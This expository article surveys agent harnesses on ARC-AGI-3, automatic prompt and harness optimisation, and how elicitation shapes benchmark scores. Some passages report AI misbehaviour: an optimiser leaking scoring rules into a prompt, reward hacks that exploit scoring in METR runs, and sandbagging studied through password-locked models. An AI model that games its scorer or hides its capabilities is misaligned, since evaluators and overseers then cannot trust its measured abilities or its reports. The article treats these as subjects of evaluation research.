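- The verification version also required the program to reproduce every recorded frame exactly, and supplied tools to check it.

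The verification version scored highest in all four main settings, sometimes narrowly, but used substantially more resources. Requiring a simulator did not always help, since the textual version beat the plain executable version in both GPT-5.5 settings. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the textual version completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The strongest model evidently did not need the additional requirements as long as it had files and code.

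These results don't show how well the harnesses would work on unseen games. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so its training data may have included them, and Rodionov did not test it on private games.

The form of the memory can matter too. When NVIDIA replaced the file-based notes of another of its agents, NOOA, with a searchable store of memories, NOOA's ARC-AGI-3 score rose by 11.8 points. This is better evidence about memory than the AVO result, because the rest of the agent stayed the same.

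### Weaker models in the same harness

In Rodionov's experiment, all four versions scored higher with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4, and higher with more reasoning effort. These gains were often larger than the differences between the versions, which suggests that the harness does not supply most of the ability. The simplification prompts helped in three of the four settings but not in the weakest, so a weak model may benefit less from the same instructions.

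Scores in the Standard harness also vary widely between models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Astra 62.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 81.2%. Fable's score is more than twice what GPT-5.6 Sol achieved on the easier public games with its reasoning retained. A better model can therefore compensate considerably for a poor harness.

Memory and tools are also not enough by themselves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the foundation's own test of OpenClaw, an agent with memory and code execution, at 5.2% on the public games, at a cost of $2,912. Two systems that coordinate several agents scored 12.3% and 20.5%. A much simpler design, a single conversation with a file of confirmed knowledge, scored 43.9%. The leaderboard does not give the model for every entry, so readers can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Most of the scores are also self-reported.

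Many smaller models still score very low. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 2.82% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 2.55% for Inkling 2 Small, without naming the harness. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in which each puzzle comes with solved examples. Inferring a rule from examples someone has chosen is evidently much easier for it than finding the rule by acting.

### Learning the rules of a game in the context

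These results bear on the first limit, that a model may only recognise tasks from its training. ARC-AGI-3 requires the kind of discovery that models did worst on in CL-bench, and models in late 2026 can do it well. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, it wrote the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state of the game.

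The learning took place in the context, so it depended on the harness keeping that context from one move to the next. A model may discover on its fifth move that a key rotates a shape, and need that fact on its two-hundredth. If the harness has discarded the fact, the model has to rediscover it. Lost information can therefore cause poor results in a long interactive test, even when the model is good at learning rules.

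*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that keeps its discoveries in a form people can inspect. It uses an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with no internet access. Each agent tests its ideas about a game in short batches of actions, then records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that remain available when the context is reset. The system's best entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, running on a single graphics card for nine hours. The winning entry, from another team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% in the final results.

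The weights of Frieder's system were not trained on the test games, so it must have learned their particular rules during use. Its general skill at such games may have come partly from earlier training. One of the selected entries used weights that reinforcement learning had already adjusted, and Frieder attributes the results to many design and training choices together.

Companies may also have trained their models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3, when solving one of the foundation's older puzzles, used the correct colour for each number although the prompt had not mentioned the colours. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training data included many such puzzles. It therefore designed the private games of ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the public ones, which makes memorised solutions an unlikely explanation for Astra's score. Practice on many other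 games could still have taught a model how to explore, which hypotheses to try and what a goal usually looks like. It would then be learning new rules by a familiar method, as people generally do with a new game.

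## Prompts and harnesses improved by automatic search

A program can do much of the trial and error in writing prompts and harnesses. It usually proposes a prompt, runs the model with it on example tasks and scores the results. It then uses the scores, and sometimes a record of the mistakes, to propose the next prompt. For example, a model might classify 30 of 50 customer complaints correctly with the first prompt, with most of the errors involving refunds. The program might then propose a prompt that explains how to classify refunds. If the model gets 36 right with the new prompt, the program keeps it and continues searching.

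Trying every prompt is impossible because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. The methods below therefore return the best prompt they found, which may be much worse than the best possible prompt.

### From token search to compiled pipelines

Early methods relied on gradients, which training uses to update a model's weights. AutoPrompt (2020) used them to estimate which token swaps in a prompt would make the right answer more likely, then tested the most promising ones. It produced hard prompts, which are made of ordinary tokens, but they often read like gibberish.

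Prompt tuning and related methods from around 2021 train a soft prompt, a set of extra vectors placed alongside those that represent the input's tokens. These vectors don't have to match any real token, so gradient descent can adjust them smoothly. But people can't read a soft prompt, it works only with the model it was trained for, and training it requires access to the model's internals.

Later methods had language models write the prompts. APE (2022) shows a model example inputs and their correct outputs, has it propose instructions that would produce those outputs, and keeps the instructions that score best. OPRO (2023) also shows the model earlier prompts and their scores. DSPy (2023) extends this approach to programs that call a model several times, for example once to write a search query and once to answer. The developer states what each call receives and returns, and DSPy builds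 the prompts, often by adding examples from successful runs. All three can work with models available only through a company's service.

### GEPA step by step

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, added a written diagnosis of errors to this loop. The user supplies a simple starting prompt, training examples, a separate validation set and a scoring program. The scoring program returns a number and, where possible, a comment, such as a compiler's error message. Each round has four steps:

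1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool, which at first holds only the starting prompt. If the system makes several kinds of model call, GEPA revises the prompt for one of them per round.
2. It runs the system on three training examples and records the reasoning, tool calls, outputs, scores and comments.
3. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
4. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same three examples. If the average score improves, GEPA tests the prompt on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool. Otherwise it discards the prompt.

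When the budget of runs is spent, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

GEPA's rule for picking a prompt in the first step helps it avoid getting stuck on one approach. Suppose there are three validation examples. Prompt A solves the first two, B solves only the third and C solves only the first. GEPA ignores C because A solves the same example and one more. It keeps B, despite its low average, because no other prompt solves the third example. It then picks between A and B at random, weighting each by the number of examples on which it is best, so A has a two-thirds chance and B has one third. With Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, this rule led to an average score of 61.3 on four tasks, compared with 54.9 for always revising the prompt with the highest average.

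One of the systems answers questions by searching Wikipedia more than once. Its starting prompt for the second search was just an instruction to write a query, given the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's final prompt included an explanation that the query should find what the first search had missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region.

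### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each question and adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 runs per task, each a scored attempt at one example.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Runs in GEPA's budget |
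|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding the articles needed to check a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following exact rules about the output) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
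| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA sometimes found its best prompt well before the budget ran out. On IFBench it needed 678 runs, which is the basis for the paper's claim of "up to 35x fewer" runs than GRPO.

The two Wikipedia tasks account for over 90% of GEPA's average lead over GRPO. Their starting prompts included almost nothing about the purpose of each search, so adding a clear explanation could help immediately. GRPO did better on AIME, where there may be less to explain in a prompt, although that test has only 30 problems.

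The comparison also covers only one small model. GRPO mostly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and takes less compute than full training, although GEPA had a similar lead over full training in a test on HoVer. And 24,000 runs is not many for reinforcement learning, since Agrawal and colleagues themselves cite projects that used hundreds of thousands. Yang and Li (2026) point out in *Compile as Hypothesis* that the run counts also leave out the calls in which a model writes new prompts. The results support using GEPA when runs are expensive and the feedback is informative, but they don't show which method would do better with many more runs.

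### What a written lesson carries

GEPA also received more information from each run than GRPO did. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit. A score of zero doesn't show whether the search query was bad, the model misread a document or the answer was in the wrong format. Reinforcement learning has to compare many runs to tell these causes apart. On HotpotQA, GEPA's comments listed the documents the system still had to find, so the model writing the next prompt could see which search had failed and write a rule for similar cases.

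GEPA also prompts that model to write down any specialised facts about the task that appear in the record. A prompt can therefore supply knowledge that the weights lack, as long as the examples or comments contain it.

*Simplicity is Enough* (2026) tested how much detailed feedback helps an agent called ReAPO revise prompts for PUPA. With GPT-5 as the agent's model, the final score was 93.1% when the feedback rated answer quality and privacy separately, and 85.3% when it gave only the total. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 93.3% with only the total, apparently by working out from the outputs what needed to change. Detailed feedback may matter less when the model writing the prompts is good at diagnosing errors.

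Detailed feedback can also raise a score by revealing how the test is scored. Yang and Li used GEPA with GPT-6 on financial analysis, and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.89. The final prompt contained parts of the scoring rules, which the optimiser had reconstructed from the failure messages. Yang and Li attribute about 0.035 of the gain to these rules and about 0.105 to better instructions, but these add up to 0.14, not the reported 0.19. Although the exact share is unclear, part of the increase doesn't reflect better financial analysis.

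### Strong models and other models

The GPT-6 result was an exception in Yang and Li's study. They tried four kinds of optimiser, including GEPA, on the reasoning model qwen3.8-flash and found no significant gain over a plain prompt. They argue that a better prompt can correct a misunderstanding about the format or the instructions, but can't make up for missing knowledge or a lack of room to answer. When they limited outputs to 150 tokens, every method scored near the bottom. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of PhD-level questions, GEPA tried 28 revisions and accepted none. Adding a fact to the prompt can help with one such question, but the same fact rarely answers another.

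Most of the comparisons on their own tasks used only 20 test examples, too few to rule out modest gains. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of six optimisers on eight models, using 559 chess puzzles. Four models improved significantly with at least one optimiser. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved the most, from 26.3% to 33.9%. No optimiser raised GPT-5.6 Luna's average, and one that added solved examples lowered it from 31.7% to 23.2%.

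Luna and Muse Spark, the two strong models that did not improve significantly, wrote by far the longest outputs before optimisation. This fits Yang and Li's finding that reasoning models have less to gain. But GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave very short answers and did not improve significantly either, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

A strong model can still score much lower when it misinterprets its instructions. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal and searched for a prompt that would lower scores without changing the task. The prompt they found mixed the instructions with trivia about honey, dolphins and the Nile, and cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. Most of the replies ended with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer, so the model's mathematical ability was probably intact.

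Evidence is mixed on whether a prompt optimised for one model helps others. Prompts that GEPA developed for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts developed for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. In the chess study, Lesort and colleagues tested prompts on models other than the ones they were developed for. Scores rose in 31 of the 49 combinations, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt behind the largest gain, which was developed for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered the scores of five of the seven other models.

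Other studies found less transfer. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts developed for one model lowered other models' accuracy by an average of 1.4% on a test of whether one text follows from another. *APO-DD* (2026) optimised prompts for separating the conversations in a group chat, and some that helped Qwen3.5-9B did worse than the starting prompt on Gemma-4-12B-it. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) attributes such failures to mismatches between the kind of edit and the kind of task rather than to chance. A correction for one model's habits may confuse another model, but an explanation of what a second search is for should help most models.

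### Playbooks and harness code

An optimiser can also change more than a prompt. Agentic Context Engineering (2025) builds a "playbook" of lessons that the model reads during later tasks. It adds and edits individual entries, so new lessons are less likely to erase old ones. Other methods edit the harness itself. In Meta-Harness, a model searches for better harness code using earlier versions, their scores and records of their runs. Agentic Harness Engineering revises tools, memory and prompts together.

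In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatic harness revision works better than spending the same number of attempts directly on the tasks. They ran a version of Agentic Harness Engineering with three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. A single attempt with the original harness succeeded 68.2% of the time. Making five attempts and letting the model choose the best raised this to 72.3%, whereas five rounds of harness revision gave 67.4%.

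The revised harnesses also did not help on new tasks. Wang and colleagues used 55 of the tasks to develop and select a harness, then tested it on the other 34. Average success on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after the revision. With so few test tasks, a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

Revising the harness worked much better on ARC-AGI-3, where Claude Opus 4.8 could change its harness for each game while playing it. Repeated attempts with a fixed harness scored 43.3. Letting the model revise its stored notes raised the score to 59.3, and letting it also write tools and other parts of the harness raised it to 77.5. One tool it wrote compared successive frames. The experiment did not test whether notes and tools from one game would help in another.

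### Revisions tested on held-out games

In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), Lehmann and Vahdati had each model write a complete harness for ARC-AGI-3, starting from little more than the rules and the software needed to connect to the game. The model then received records of how the harness had performed on five development games, and could revise the code twice. No person edited the code or gave advice between versions. The study covered nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, with three separate attempts at each, for a total of 27 harnesses. Testing all three versions of each harness on 25 games took 2,025 evaluations.

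After two revisions, the average score had risen by 8.42 points on the development games but by only 2.80 on the 20 games held out from the revisions. The 95% interval for the held-out change runs from a loss of 1.44 points to a gain of 7.35, so the average may not have improved at all, though a useful gain is also possible. Fifteen harnesses improved on the held-out games and twelve got worse.

One of GPT-5.6 Sol's harnesses improved its score on the held-out games from 29.2 to 53.6 after its second revision, which changed how it used memory and limited the number of actions. Another harness's score fell from 44.0 to 22.0 over two revisions that replaced a continuing conversation with separate calls and short notes. The cost per game also fell, from about $31 to $7. Small changes in score mean little, because the scores from ten tests of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of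 about four points.

Gains on development tasks tend to overstate real improvement, partly because an optimiser selects the prompts or harnesses that scored well. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is scored on its own random sample of 50 questions. On average, the highest score will be about 82% by luck alone. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) found that 17 optimised prompts gained 7.9 points on validation examples but only 5.2 on test examples.

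The gap in Lehmann and Vahdati's main result probably arose because the revisions fitted the five development games too closely. Selection can't explain it, because they always counted the second revision, whatever its score. Choosing whichever of the three versions scored best on the development games would have raised the held-out gain to 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. This rule would have kept the original harness in nine cases. The models were also free to keep the original, but all 54 revisions changed at least 84 lines of code. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of the rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a new test.

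More varied training tasks and stricter rules for accepting changes may also help. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws each batch of training tasks from five benchmarks, so an edit has to work across all of them. Lehmann and Vahdati cite another method, RRSI, whose improvements did carry over to new tasks after 20 to 40 rounds. It limits the size of edits and accounts for noise and cost before accepting them.

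Most of the models could have done better with a different harness. Claude Opus 5's final harnesses averaged 40.0 on the held-out games at extra-high effort, while Tycho, a harness developed with human guidance, scored 100 on every public game with the same model and effort setting. Tycho's developers used all the public games when choosing its design, so the comparison favours Tycho. GPT-6 Astra had much less room to improve, since its own final harnesses scored between 92.6 and 97.6.

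## How prompting changes a capability measurement

A benchmark score depends on the prompt, the harness, and the budget of tokens and attempts as well as the model, but benchmark tables usually list one score per model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 98.6% with another, at the same reasoning effort. Differences in setup can also change which of two models scores higher.

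### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

In December 2023, Google announced that its model Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, the broad exam of school and university subjects, and compared this with 86.4% for GPT-4. But the two scores came from different methods. GPT-4 had five solved examples in its prompt and answered directly. Gemini Ultra wrote 32 chains of thought for each question. If enough of them agreed, the majority answer counted, and if not, the model's direct answer did. Google's technical report also compared the models under the same method:

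| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Five examples, direct answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 chains of thought, with the direct answer as a fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini Ultra trailed GPT-4 by 2.7 points with the first method and led by 2.7 with the second. The fallback rule caused the reversal, since a plain vote among 32 reasoning chains gave Gemini Ultra only 85.0%.

Both rankings are correct for the conditions that produced them. The first is more relevant to someone who wants a quick answer, and the second to someone willing to run 32 attempts. Google had developed the fallback rule while testing its own model. In the same month, Microsoft researchers reported that GPT-4 scored 90.10%, just above Gemini Ultra's 90.04%, using an extended version of Medprompt, a prompting method tuned for GPT-4.

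### Estimating the elicitation gap

If *S*(*m*, *e*) is the true average score of model *m* in set-up *e*, which includes the prompt, harness and budget, then the elicitation gap for a test with set-up *e*₀ is

$$\text{gap} = \max_{e \in E} S(m, e) - S(m, e_0)$$

*E* is the set of set-ups that count as fair, which excludes those that supply the answer. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, propose that a model has a capability if it performs well with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself provide the capability. In their example, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not.

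Nobody can try every set-up in *E*, so testers estimate the gap by comparing a basic set-up with the best one they have found. This estimate is a lower bound on the gap, just as the best score is a lower bound on the capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists techniques for finding better set-ups, including prompts that encourage planning, tools such as a command line, choosing among several answers, and agent harnesses.

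Elicitation can make a large difference to a measured score. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 33% of a set of real software issues with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. Starace also tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a test that requires browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Each model ran in three harnesses: a ReAct loop, a design with separate roles for planning, acting and rating, and one that wrote a full plan before carrying it out.

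On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst harness was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5. The Opus figure excludes runs affected by a software defect. When Starace counted those runs as wrong answers, the gap was 14 points. The ReAct loop used a different web tool than the other two harnesses, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a harness's design from the effect of its tools.

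On the harder questions, the most capable of the three Claude models gained the most from the structured harnesses. This did not support Starace's prediction, made before collecting data, that the most capable models would depend least on the harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with the plan-first harness was both the cheapest and the most accurate combination on the harder questions, so better elicitation didn't have to cost more.

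Experts disagree about how often such effects change rankings. *Frontier Lag* cites 2024 work by the AI evaluator METR in which elicitation mattered much more than model version on certain agent tasks. A 2026 study of 33 harnesses and eight benchmarks, cited by Starace, found that changing the harness made scores harder to predict but left the order of the models stable. Rankings may stay the same when the models' scores are far apart, or when a harness raises them all by about the same amount. Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 had similar scores, and the method raised one more than the other.

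Published papers often test older models or use weak set-ups, which adds a further gap that *Frontier Lag* calls the publication elicitation gap. According to Starace, an audit of 4,766 papers found that the typical paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier, on an index that combines many benchmarks, at the time of testing.

### The compute-equivalent gain

A gain of ten points can be easy on one benchmark and very hard on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted gains into a common unit, the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. They call it the compute-equivalent gain, and it takes four steps to calculate:

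1. Measure the score of a model that was trained with an amount of compute *C*, without the technique.
2. Measure its score with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model would need to reach the second score without the technique.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters did better with solved examples in its prompt than the 175-billion-parameter model did without any. OpenAI trained both on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their size, and the larger model used about 26 times as much. The examples therefore helped the smaller model more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have.

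On two other tests, examples were worth only about a twofold increase. Chain of thought was worth about a ninefold increase on the GSM8K word problems, where it helped the 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than scaling up to 540 billion parameters did. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain of thought in newer models.

The review covered tools, agents, answer selection and fine-tuning as well as prompts. Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would, while fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The gains varied widely by technique and task. Toolformer, a model trained to use tools, was no better at translation even though it had access to a translation system. Instruction tuning improved instruction following more than a 3,900-fold increase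 in compute would, but brought no gain on many other language tasks.

The measure depends on the baseline as well as the technique. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 may have done badly on SuperGLUE without examples partly because it misinterpreted the format of the questions. If so, a better instruction would have raised the baseline and reduced the measured benefit of the examples. The figures come from other researchers' experiments, most of which were not designed for this comparison. The definition assumes that each model makes the best use of its training compute, but the GPT-3 models were all trained on the same amount of text regardless of size. When a model can't do a task at all without a harness, there may be no equivalent amount of training compute.

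Even so, the estimates were a reason not to judge a model's risks only by what it could do on release. Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures take effect before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, to allow for techniques that people develop later.

### Scores at larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by AISI, measured how much the token budget matters by giving models far more tokens than usual. The harness summarised long histories and let a model submit up to 999 answers in each attempt. In one condition, the harness told the model whether each answer was correct. In the other, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

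The main experiment tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The table gives the average gain from the usual budget to the largest one:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
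| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. That does not explain the HealthBench result, where scores barely changed even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. According to The Decoder, AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and does little when feedback is missing or delayed.

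The gains varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, since an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model had no way to identify it. This is closer to pass@*k* than to the accuracy of a single reply. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the condition without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

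On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit raised its score by 25.2 points when it learned whether its answers were correct, and by 9.3 when it didn't. The higher figure is more relevant to someone who can test each answer, such as an attacker who can see whether an exploit works, than to someone who asks a factual question because they don't know the answer.

Small token budgets can also hide progress between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earlier, while later models generally kept improving as the budget grew. On a set of 71 cybersecurity challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models did better mostly because they solved harder tasks, and did so more consistently. They also used fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, but this reduction was less consistent.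 Testers who stopped at a small budget would have missed some of the tasks that only the newer models could solve.

McFadyen and colleagues kept their methods simple and describe the results as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit. A flat curve therefore shows only that more tokens didn't help in that harness, and the model might still do better with other tools.

### Prompts chosen with too much help

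The lower bound holds for a model's true average score in a fair set-up. A reported score can be higher than that average, and one reason is how testers choose the prompt.

Researchers often describe a prompt with five solved examples as "few-shot", even if they used hundreds of other labelled examples to choose its wording. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argue that the number of examples reported should include these others. If a tester has 1,000 labelled examples for choosing a prompt, the fair comparison is with a method that trains on all 1,000. They also criticize the GPT-3 paper on these grounds, because Brown and colleagues tried different phrasings and numbers of examples to improve accuracy on validation data.

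Perez and colleagues tested how well a prompt can be chosen from five examples alone. Nine models, including four sizes of GPT-3, completed statements of fact such as "The birthplace of Dante was". The statements covered 41 types of fact, with an average of 12 candidate prompts for each type. One selection method, cross-validation, measures how well the model predicts each example when the other four are in the prompt. The other measures how well the model predicts each example from the ones before it.

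Prompts chosen this way were on average 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best prompts chosen with held-out data. They closed only 20–40% of the accuracy gap between an average prompt and the best one. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. Across the models, selection had about a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by around 13% compared with an average prompt.

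A prompt chosen with plenty of data may be better, and its score may be accurate. But it is wrong to say the model learned the task from five examples if the tester needed many more to find the prompt. The extra data may not matter if the question is, for example, whether a model can help with a dangerous task, since a determined user could collect it too.

### The best of twenty equal prompts

Testers make a different mistake when they choose a prompt and report its score on the same questions. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 50% with each of 20 prompts, and the tester tries them all on 200 questions. The standard error of each score is

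$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 3.5 \text{ points}$$

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt will appear to score about 56.6%, or 6.6 points too high.

This assumes that the errors are independent. In practice, the prompts usually share the same questions, and an easy set of questions raises all the scores together. That doesn't help one prompt look better than another. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the expected excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ):

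| Prompts tried | 200 questions, independent errors | 200 questions, correlation of 0.5 | 2,000 questions, independent errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 4.1 points | 2.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 20 | 6.6 points | 4.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 8.9 points | 6.3 points | 2.8 points |

A company that tries 20 prompts on its own model and one on a competitor's could therefore report that its model is several points ahead when the two are equally good. This could happen unintentionally, because it is natural to try a few more prompts after a disappointing score.

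Comparisons of the best and worst set-up have a similar problem. Starace's gap is the highest of three scores minus the lowest, so it can't be negative. If three equally good harnesses each had an independent error of 3 points, the expected gap would still be about 5 points. So the 6-point gap for GPT-5.5 is weak evidence that the harness affects its score, but the 28-point gap for Opus is far too large to be explained by random error.

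### Separate data, many prompts and stated budgets

The simplest remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. If the tester in the example chose from the 20 prompts using 100 questions and tested the winner on the other 100, its score would average 50%, as it should. The score would be less precise, however, because the standard error is 5 points on 100 questions, compared with 3.5 on all 200. Testers can avoid this loss of precision by collecting extra questions for choosing the prompt.

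Evaluators can also report results for many prompts instead of one. Phi-4 scored 38.2% on reworded problems when it had to succeed under every wording and 99.2% when it had to succeed under just one, so no single figure describes a model like this. The average and spread across ordinary prompts are a good guide to what a typical user can expect. Someone who needs a dependable system will care more about how many problems it solves under every wording. A safety evaluator is usually most interested in the score from the best prompt, but needs to confirm that score on new questions.

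McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of performance against the number of tokens and comparing generations of models at the same token budgets over a wide range. They also recommend describing the rest of the protocol, including how many answers the model may submit, what feedback it gets and which answer counts, since each of these changed the results in their experiment.

### Capabilities hidden on purpose

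A low score can mean that nobody has found a good enough set-up. It could also mean that a developer trained the model to do badly on the test, or that the model underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Better prompt wording might not raise the score in either of the last two cases.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In ordinary estimates of the elicitation gap, a model's full performance is unknown. Here, the researchers could measure it by using the password, then see how much of it each elicitation method recovered.

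Without the password, ordinary prompts showed only the weaker performance. Further training on a few good answers usually restored most of the hidden ability in programming and mathematics, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also helped restore ability on others. Training on poor answers restored less. When good answers weren't available but the researchers could score the model's attempts, reinforcement learning often worked.

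Such a small amount of training is unlikely to have taught the models these skills from scratch. But the experiment compared fine-tuning mainly with default prompting, so it doesn't show that a thorough search for prompts would have failed. *The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), tested prompting more directly. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), that study found that both prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden capabilities, and recommended fine-tuning. Activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model as it runs, did not work in the study.

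*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* revises the last result. Steering with a different way of changing the activations recovered as much capability as fine-tuning in password-locked models, without updating the weights. It failed on models whose abilities were hidden by circuit-breaking, so a method that works on one kind of lock may not work on another.

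Researchers put the locks in all of these models. A model that learned to sandbag in some other way might be harder to unlock, and good demonstrations may not exist if its hidden abilities exceed those of people. Still, the results are a strong reason for evaluators to use fine-tuning as well as prompts, particularly for models with downloadable weights, which anyone can train further. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability only if a prompt can bring it out, so a model could lack a capability by their definition and still gain it with a little training.

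### How METR elicits models

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model is expected to complete 50% of the time. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate the time horizon, METR plots the model's success rate against task length, fits a curve, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

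METR (2024) proposed that evaluators start with basic elicitation, then look at the remaining failures and treat those that more elicitation could easily fix differently from the rest. For example, a model that repeatedly uses the wrong format for a command may need only a small change to the harness, whereas one that can't find a bug after many sensible attempts may lack the ability. At the time, METR had not yet done a full evaluation this way.

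METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure that separates elicitation from measurement. Staff first run the model on a small development set of tasks to choose a harness and fix failures that seem unrelated to ability. They then run it on a larger, separate test set, which is the remedy for selection bias described above. They do six independent runs per task because a model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

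After the runs, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens, since too few would make the score too low. It also searches for reward hacks, which make the score too high because the model gets credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff look for others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before METR changes any scores. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

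Evaluators have not always put equal effort into elicitation for each model. Starace notes that METR's original time-horizon paper reports two to three engineer-weeks of work on harnesses for two of its models and less for the others. METR treated the results as reasonable lower bounds, but uneven effort makes comparisons between models less certain. If the newer models in a series received more effort, progress would look faster than it was.

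In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks and new evaluation software, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new values were generally within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). This suggests the results don't depend heavily on one set of tasks or one piece of software, though wide intervals make such agreement more likely.

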